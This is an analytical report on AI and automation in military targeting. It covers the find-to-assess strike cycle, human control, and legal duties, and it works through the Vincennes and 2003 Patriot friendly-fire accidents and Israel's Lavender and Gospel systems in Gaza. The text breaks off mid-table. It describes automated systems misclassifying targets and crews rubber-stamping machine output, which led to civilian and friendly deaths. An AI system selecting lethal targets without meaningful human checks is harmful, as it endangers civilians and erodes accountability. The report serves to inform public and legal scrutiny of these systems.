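# Immature AI in weapons targeting and battlefield decisions: the risks and the role of human control

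## How targets are chosen and where AI enters

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking what the attack did. NATO's manual *AJP-3.9* counts any area, structure, object, person or group of people as a possible target; the United States uses a somewhat narrower definition. By the 1980s, the American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis could fire on incoming aircraft and missiles by themselves once their crews switched that function on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of a programmer's instructions, is newer. Such software now finds possible targets in satellite images, ranks them and proposes weapons, and in some munitions it steers the last part of the flight.

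Armed forces have put some of this software into use before anyone understood well how it fails. They usually answer that concern by saying that a person still decides. How much that person adds depends on their stage in the process, the information they have at that point and the time they have to decide.

### One strike, step by step

American officers divide a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *JP 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for targeting across the US services, lists what each step has to produce. The US Army also teaches a four-step version, described in the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*: decide, detect, deliver and assess. In an invented example, a truck that carries and launches ballistic missiles has parked beside a farm.

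A planned air strike follows a cycle of about 72 hours, from the commander's guidance to the day of flying. The truck will not stay in place that long, so the staff use dynamic targeting. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, this changes the timing of the steps but not their substance.

**Find.** A satellite passes over and takes an optical or radar image. Computer vision, software that labels objects in pictures, marks the truck as a probable launcher. *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, from the US Field Artillery Association, describes algorithms that detect launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in such images, and says the results reach the whole staff in real time. In the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, a yellow box appears around the object, and an analyst has to review the label. *What Is Maven Smart System,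 and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why nobody proposes going back to doing this by eye. It cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. People will therefore probably never look at most of what the software leaves unmarked.

**Fix.** The staff turn more sensors on the truck. They need a positive identification, a location accurate enough to aim a weapon and an estimate of how long the truck will stay. Software helps mainly by putting drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, that map drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

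**Track.** A sensor follows the truck and software updates its position. If the sensor loses the truck, the staff go back to the fix step, or perhaps to the beginning.

**Target.** This step contains the decision and most of the checking. Officers confirm that hitting the truck serves the commander's aims, that the law and the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) permit it, and that the site is on no list of protected places. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and seek approval. Software ranks the available aircraft and guns by distance, fuel and time to strike. It can also search reports for signs of civilians nearby, as Air & Space Forces Magazine shows in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*

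Suppose the truck now starts its engine. In a scenario like this in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead, and the software offers a bomb with a larger blast and a revised estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out making this judgment "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

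**Engage.** After approval, Maven can send the target data and fire order directly to the artillery's command system, so nobody retypes coordinates. The people carrying out the attack must keep checking for changes on the ground that would alter the decision.

**Assess.** Analysts check the target again with sensors and make a first estimate of the damage. Officers do not normally order a second attack on that estimate alone unless the weapon plainly missed. A fuller assessment later covers the damage, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians. Software supplies the video and stores the reports. A force can also discover at this step that the truck was a milk tanker. If it skimps on the assessment, it will keep trusting a detector that makes such mistakes.

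### Decision support and autonomous weapons

In the truck's case, software had a part in all six steps, but a person still approved the attack. That makes the software an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. By contrast, once somebody activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets "without further intervention by an operator", in the US Defense Department's wording, which JURIST quotes in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). Such a system need not contain any AI, and some lawyers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

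*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, compares the two kinds of system. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission. People decide beforehand what type of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and the weapon applies that general decision to whatever its sensors detect. Decision-support systems are also used before the mission, to draw up target lists, and after it, in the assessment. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian car for a military one, it attacks the car unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

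Because of that last difference, many officials regard decision support as the safer category. Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), think this conclusion is premature because the software increasingly identifies, selects and nominates targets. A commander who picks from a ranked list still makes a choice, but the ranking has already determined which candidates get attention.

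Decision support is harder to distinguish from an autonomous weapon when time is short. Representatives of Palantir, which builds Maven's software, described an example to the defence publisher Janes (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). The software sends a target over a military data link to the computer that controls an aircraft's weapons, and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. This is nominally decision support. But if the pilot has only five seconds, they can see a position and perhaps a symbol, with no time to ask which image the label came from, how old it is or who checked it. Releasing the missile then adds a short delay but hardly any judgement to the software's selection. If an officer on the ground examined the target properly ten minutes earlier, a human did make the decision, but it was the officer rather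 than the pilot. If nobody did, the aircraft is close to being an autonomous weapon, even with a pilot aboard. Blanchard and Bruun call decision support in this condition a "de facto" autonomous weapon.

This time pressure is partly intended. Probasco, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), studied the US Army corps that developed Maven through exercises with a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. She reports that army leaders hope firing units will make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough time to assess a tank in an empty desert, but it is very little for a truck beside a farm, which could be civilian.

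### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe the human role by where it sits in relation to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if every attack needs their approval. A person is on the loop if they watch a system that will attack unless they stop it. People are out of the loop if they have no part in the attack once the weapon is launched.

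The same weapon can move from one category to another when its crew is ordered to switch modes. Patriot has a manual mode, in which the crew is in the loop because the operator must order each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires on the targets it has selected. In automatic mode, the crew is on the loop only if it is watching and has time to intervene.

Armed forces have practical reasons to take people out of the loop. A weapon that needs no radio link keeps working where the enemy jams the signal, and it can wait longer and react faster than a crew, as Transformer notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Terminal guidance is an intermediate case, which *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats separately from full autonomy. A person chooses the target, the link drops, and the munition steers itself over the last stretch. The person is in the loop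 when the target is chosen but not at impact, so "in the loop" means little unless one specifies the step.

The phrase also doesn't cover how well the person is paying attention. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), questions whether the mere presence of an authorising human is the central safeguard. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), calls for "meaningful human control", which includes keeping speed and scale within what users can mentally handle. States still dispute what that standard should contain.

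### The three legal duties

The law of war applies whichever type of system a force uses. Its main text on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the three duties below as binding.

Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, so they must determine whether the truck really is a launcher.

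The proportionality rule (Article 51) forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Even if the truck is a lawful target, the strike may be unlawful if the family is at home and the launcher is empty and broken. Software can estimate how many people a blast would reach, but there is no formula for weighing that harm against the military advantage, so deciding whether it is excessive remains a matter of judgement.

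Under the rule on precautions (Article 57), attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Speed weakens this duty more than any other, because when the attacker chooses a faster pace, a check that was feasible in ten minutes may not be feasible in ten seconds.

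Autonomous weapons and decision support make these duties harder to meet in different ways. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the legal assessment before activation, and it can go out of date while the weapon is flying, for example if a bus arrives or the launcher leaves. The user of decision support assesses each attack at the time, but uses information that software has filtered. Blanchard and Bruun report wide agreement that the law lets people rely on machines to some extent and that people remain responsible, but how much reliance the law allows is unsettled.

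### What "immature" means

A targeting system, whether new or old, is immature when its users cannot say how often it will be wrong in the conditions in which they are about to use it. One can check for this, and it usually results from a few specific gaps.

The most obvious gap is a lack of testing in the conditions where a system will be used. A developer may have measured its error rates in summer, in open country, with one type of camera, against an enemy who was not hiding. If a force then uses the system in a city in winter, those rates may not apply, and the force does not know how often the system will make mistakes.

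It often does not carry over, because the conditions a model meets in use differ from those it learned from, a problem called distribution shift. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that these systems are "trained, not programmed" and that nobody can reliably predict their behaviour outside the range of their training, though it also accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy. Probasco reports that soldiers testing Maven noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that developers working alongside them improved it. The soldiers were in a programme built around regular exercises, with engineers within reach, whereas a unit in combat may have neither.

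Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. A detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It correctly flags 90 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 99 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are real targets, is 90 out of 189, or 48 percent. If snow raises the false-alarm rate to 3 percent, precision drops to 23 percent. Even if the error rates stay at their original levels, precision falls to about 8 percent when the enemy withdraws 90 of the launchers and civilian trucks take their place. A test score from one battlefield is therefore of little use for predicting precision on the next unless one also knows how common real targets are there.

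Input data can be wrong even when the model is good. If a database lists a building as a barracks but the army moved out years ago, even flawless software will pass on the error and rank the building among the other targets. The useful measure here is the date on which somebody last verified each entry.

Some errors cannot be explained. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, gives a label and a score without a reason that a person can inspect. Investigators may be able to show that it mistook a tanker for a launcher but not know which feature misled it, so they cannot say what else it will mistake. Blanchard and Bruun add that such faults can be barely perceptible to the user and are sometimes discovered only after serious harm.

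Many systems attach a confidence score to each target, which can help analysts spot likely errors only if it is calibrated. In a calibrated system, about nine in ten detections marked 90 percent likely are correct. Distribution shift, where conditions differ from those in the training data, tends to worsen calibration as well as accuracy, and a model can give an unfamiliar object a high score. Analysts may then see equally high scores when the model is working well and when it is not, so the score gives them no cue to slow down.

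### Two views of the danger

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the main danger is. Some think it is machine autonomy, because a weapon that chooses its own targets can misjudge them without anyone in a position to notice. Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), warns that such weapons would put civilians in grave danger.

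On the other view, the main danger is misuse by forces, crews or developers who lack the training, data, testing or discipline that safe use requires. They can do great harm even with software that only makes recommendations, while a careful force with a well-tested autonomous weapon might do less harm than a tired crew working by hand.

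## Three earlier accidents with automated air defence: the Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air-defence crews ran into these problems long before machine learning because they already relied on automation to deal with missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for people to do everything by hand. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot and the Vincennes's combat system, Aegis, followed rules that engineers had written and did not use machine learning. Investigators of the Patriot accidents could therefore name the criteria at fault, which is often impossible with a neural network.

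### The Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The Iran–Iraq War had spread to shipping in the Persian Gulf, and the year before, Iraq had hit the American frigate USS Stark by mistake. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai on a course towards the gunfight.

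The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the crew's testimony and the ship's computer tapes, which recorded the radar data and the buttons that operators pressed.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis (feet) | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
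| 10:17 | 47 | – | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | An operator checks the airline schedule; the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | Radio warnings begin |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that this may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
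| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of a descent begin; the captain decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles leave the ship and hit the airliner at 8 miles |

The F-14 label came from a transponder signal. Transponders answer coded radio queries, in a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Flight 655 answered throughout in a mode that airliners use, but the identification supervisor also saw a single reply in a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The reply probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the screen as it took off, but the query device did not follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the device kept querying the area around the airfield, and replies could travel unusually far in that day's weather. Aegis itself never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

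The altitude error is harder to explain. Captain Will Rogers received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer, whose own console showed it climbing, began to report over the internal circuit that it was descending. By the end he was shouting. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The investigators also thought he might have read out distances that others took for altitudes. Rogers's adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on a console in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking and later testified that he "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers was watching the gunboats on large screens that could not show altitude in real time.

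The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a different explanation. Aegis had first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then changed it to 4131 and gave the old number to an American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. An entry in the 1988 timeline fits this explanation. At 10:22 an operator briefly called up track 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. But the petty officer recalled reporting a descent at 11 and 9 miles, which were the airliner's distances. The reused number may have started the mistake, but it can hardly explain all of it.

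Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone, and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and had ignored every warning, and Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. Recent experience also made an airliner seem unlikely, since only two of the 150 aircraft that American ships in the area had challenged in the previous month were airliners. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had himself repeated the crew's mistake in public when he first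 said that the airliner was diving outside its air corridor.

The best evidence against Crowe's view comes from the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away. Its captain saw the same aircraft climbing, detected none of an F-14's radar emissions, and judged it harmless. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying at his ship. He did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own, so misplaced trust in a machine contributed to this accident too.

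The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a query device that follows the selected aircraft, but no disciplinary action. Identifying aircraft correctly has remained difficult. In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, shot down an American F/A-18F after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile (Newdick, 2026, *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*).

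### How Patriot classified what it saw

Patriot crews can order each shot themselves in semi-automatic mode or let the system fire on its own in automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that Safeguard's logic was reasonable for a nuclear war, but that Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where the airspace was more cluttered and mistakes were more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for semi-automatic operation. Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks in 1992, but by his account it had no effect.

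The system classified objects mainly by how they flew. Its radar measured an object's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, and whether it was flying in a pair, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The computer compared these measurements with stored criteria for each type of threat and treated a missing IFF reply as a further sign of hostility. The crew saw the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon by itself does not show how close the match was.

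Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, covered models from around the world instead of only those that Iraq might have. The criteria were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the pilot began to descend, and a Patriot battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into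 the battery's equipment.

The RAF board found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds, while The Cove gives three minutes from classification to impact. These figures may cover different intervals, but the board's is the best supported because it had the flight recorder and witness statements. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

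Other information might have made the crew hesitate, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they had little idea of what else was in the air.

It is not entirely clear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. Hawley's description of the later changes implies that batteries had been using the automatic mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the operating procedure "largely automatic". In either mode, the crew had a chance to prevent the shot.

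*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence. The RAF board treated the transponder failure as one of eight contributory factors, along with the broad criteria, the crew's training and flight routes that took no account of the Patriot batteries. The RAF board's explanation is more convincing. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF had already performed poorly in many exercises, so a failure to reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

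### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone switched them back to "ready".

In Hawley's account, this safeguard led directly to the next accident. Near Karbala, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which carried its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

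In Central Command's version, which Newdick recounts, one battery mistook the jet for a missile and alerted the command centre. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was under attack. Because the reports agreed, everyone grew more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two versions conflict on whether anybody meant to fire. If Central Command is right, the staff gave the agreement too much weight, since two batteries with the same classification software can easily make the same error.

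Patriot's record shows how a low error rate can mislead. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days. Patriot fired two wrongful shots, roughly one per 20,000 sorties, which would look excellent in a test. But those two shots were 18 percent of its 11 engagements, because real targets were so rare.

### Training and trust

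The crews largely did what the Army had taught them. Hawley found that Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but upgrades did not fully fix the fault and training did not cover it. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft.

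More practice would have helped, but Hawley thinks the operator's role is itself a problem. In automatic mode the operator monitors the system instead of controlling it, a role that engineers call supervisory control. People are bad at this because their attention fades when nothing happens, and with little hands-on work they lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation they need to step in. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training for the role would be.

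Hawley had warned the Army in advance, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software, and it called for giving them more control. Hawley and the board both still accept that a mass missile attack could require automation.

Some of the causes lay in how the Pentagon had bought the weapons years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot accidents as examples of flawed software development and acquisition. Hawley writes that officials usually fix a new system's requirements at the start and leave most serious testing until the design is nearly complete. If a test then shows that operators cannot do their part, there is rarely time or money for a redesign.

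### Opposite errors

The Vincennes crew overrode correct data from their machines, whereas the Patriot crews accepted incorrect data. Telling crews to trust their machines more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely, and telling them to trust the machines less would have had the reverse effect. Controlled experiments are needed to find out which tendency is more common, because three accidents cannot show that.

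The two accidents also differed in which checks could have helped. On the Vincennes, the adviser needed only to glance at his console. The Patriot crew would have seen the same wrong icon if they had looked at the screen again when the Tornado appeared, so they needed information from outside the system, such as a radio call to someone who knew that friendly jets were coming home.

Agreement between people could not replace such a check. Three other crew members on the Vincennes supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached that view independently. The crew members had all been listening to reports over the same busy circuits, much as the staff near Karbala had been hearing one another's alarms.

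### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, was the first to react after the F/A-18 was lost. It withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but it also launched no more missiles, so this is weak evidence that the system had become safer. The restriction is also risky, because a ballistic missile may hit before the battery receives approval to fire. Similar limits were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

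The Army revised the software and tested a new battalion-level coordination centre, similar to the control room of an Aegis ship, so that firing decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. In the operational test, Hawley reported, attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training without reaching the required standard, so the test was a poor guide to what the new equipment could do with a competent crew.

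By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions, and instructors were using cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought that perhaps the most important change was the acceptance that Patriot could be wrong. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, the same kinds of mistakes continued, especially when events departed from the script.

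## Target generation in Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who judged one icon at a time, Israeli intelligence officers in Gaza had thousands of names and buildings to judge. Their software could propose more targets than anyone had time to investigate.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Over the next 35 days the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) attacked 15,000 targets in the Gaza Strip, around 430 a day. In the 51-day war there in 2014, it had attacked at most about 120 a day. These counts come from *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation published in November 2023 by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Its sources said that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets within weeks in earlier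 campaigns. In 2019 the IDF set up a division of several hundred people to find more targets with the help of AI. Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, later recalled that the IDF used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new software produced 100 a day in the 2021 campaign.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that most public information about how officers used this software comes from +972 Magazine's interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence personnel. Yuval Abraham, who interviewed them, explains in the magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three sources for a claim when he has only testimony. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully check the account unless the IDF opens its systems. Other evidence supports some parts of the account,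 while other parts rest on a single officer's testimony.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. It runs hundreds of predictive algorithms over a store of data that the IDF calls "the pool", according to the Israeli news site Ynet, and recommends targets such as tunnels and rockets. Analysts review the recommendations and senior officers approve them. In the first weeks of the war the IDF worked through a database of targets it had compiled over years. The NZ Herald reports that when those targets ran low, the IDF turned to the Gospel, which could quickly produce hundreds more.

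The IDF said in a press release of 2 November 2023, quoted in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, that its goal was a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and a person's identification. A match is good evidence that the software is right only if the person reached their view independently. A member of the target division told +972 Magazine that the staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. An analyst in that position will often agree with the software whether or not it is right.

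### How Lavender scores people

Six intelligence officers who served in the war described Lavender for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They said it analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

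The best independent evidence for this is a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The officer described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used a method called positive unlabeled learning. Engineers give the model a list of known militants, the positives, along with data on many other people whom nobody has labeled as militants or civilians. The model finds traits that the known militants share and ranks everyone else by how closely they match.

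This method suits problems in which only some of the positives are known. But the training data contain no confirmed civilians, so they cannot be used to measure directly how often the model mistakes a civilian for a militant. To find that out, people have to check the model's output by hand.

A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who then commanded Unit 8200, describes a "target machine" very similar to Lavender. Its examples of incriminating traits include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza, and residents were constantly losing, lending and replacing phones. If Lavender used those traits, the war would have made ordinary people look more like militants, which would be a severe case of distribution shift.

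Some of Lavender's errors were already in its training data. A source who had worked with the system's data scientists said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A model trained on such a list will mark other rescue workers, and those results will be correct by the standard of its training data. Officers said that Lavender also marked police, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

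Four of the sources said the system had marked some 37,000 people at its peak. That figure is the number of people on the list at one setting, not the number the IDF attacked or killed. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said the number changed constantly with the definition of an operative. On days without enough targets, his superiors shouted for more and the officers attacked at a lower threshold. Each reduction added people whom the model rated as less likely to be militants.

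### The check before a strike

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to mark a person for killing at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior operative, find his address and find out when he was there. About two weeks into this war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names marked by Lavender and found 90 percent of them correct. The IDF then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name.

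According to B. and the other sources, the only check left for officers was to confirm that the target was a man, because neither group has women in its military wing. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checked dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The 20 seconds is B.'s estimate of his own practice, so it is weaker evidence than the figure of 37,000.

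The content of the check mattered at least as much as its length. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, the officer would hear a woman's voice and stop, but if he had given it to his brother or son, the officer would hear a man and approve. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind, and listening to the same voice for a full minute would not have caught them. Like the Patriot crew that faced the Tornado, the officer needed information from outside the system.

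A third program, "Where's Daddy?", followed marked people through their phones and alerted officers when someone it was tracking came home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the IDF uses a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works. The officers said the IDF preferred to attack people at home because they were easiest to find there, as its surveillance records could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped.

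Even when a target is correctly identified, a strike can hit the wrong house. Human Rights Watch warns that neither cell-tower nor GPS data can place a phone accurately enough for a precision attack, and Gaza had lost most of its electricity and much of its telephone network. On 10 October 2023 an Israeli strike on an apartment building in Gaza City killed 40 people. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. The strike came before the IDF adopted Lavender's lists wholesale, so it is not evidence of how accurate Lavender was, but it shows how many people an error of location can kill.

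The officers' accounts differ on how long the IDF worked this way. One, "E.", said that the IDF bombed junior militants in large numbers only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said that the wholesale use of Lavender's lists began at about that point and grew over the following weeks. If E. is right, Lavender's lists account for far fewer deaths than the other testimony implies. The sources said that by April 2024 the IDF had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for attacks on homes, partly because of American pressure.

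### The Israeli military's account

The IDF rejects most of this. In an April 2024 statement, published in full by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided and that its aircraft calculated the release point for the rest.

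A longer IDF (2024) description, last updated on 19 October 2026, sets out the procedure. A trained and authorised analyst must identify every target and show that it meets the legal definition of one. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification. Staff from other professions add their assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after considering operational, legal, policy and humanitarian factors. The procedures do not allow approval by category. Before each attack, the staff must take feasible precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of that strike.

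In the same description, the Gospel suggests physical objects for an analyst to consider, and the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion. Lavender organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, which staff regularly update and verify. Neither tool may be the sole basis for a target. The IDF adds that the tools produce only intelligence an analyst could reach without them, never select targets autonomously, and reduce the chance of mistakes. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Associated Press in 2025 that the tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy".

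Much of this is compatible with the officers' accounts, since the IDF describes what its rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure. The rules require an analyst to examine every name, but the IDF's statements do not say how long this takes or give error rates. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using the technology to produce targets on a large scale. Nadibaidze and colleagues mention another way to reconcile the accounts, which is that the IDF intended Lavender as a repository for looking up persons of interest, but officers came to use it to validate targets.

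The accounts contradict each other on two points. The IDF denies predicting who is a militant, yet the Unit 8200 officer said of his tool in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The lecture is more convincing than the denial because he gave it before the war, when he was not arguing a side in this dispute. The IDF also denies approving civilian deaths by category, but the officers described fixed limits. Abraham says that The New York Times later confirmed one of those limits, 20 civilians for a low-ranking militant.

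### What a 90 percent success rate means

The reported 90 percent does not mean that Lavender was right about nine in ten of the people it assessed. Suppose, in an invented population, that 30,000 of 1,000,000 people are militants and that a classifier is right 90 percent of the time about both militants and everyone else. It would flag 27,000 militants and 97,000 people who are not militants.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
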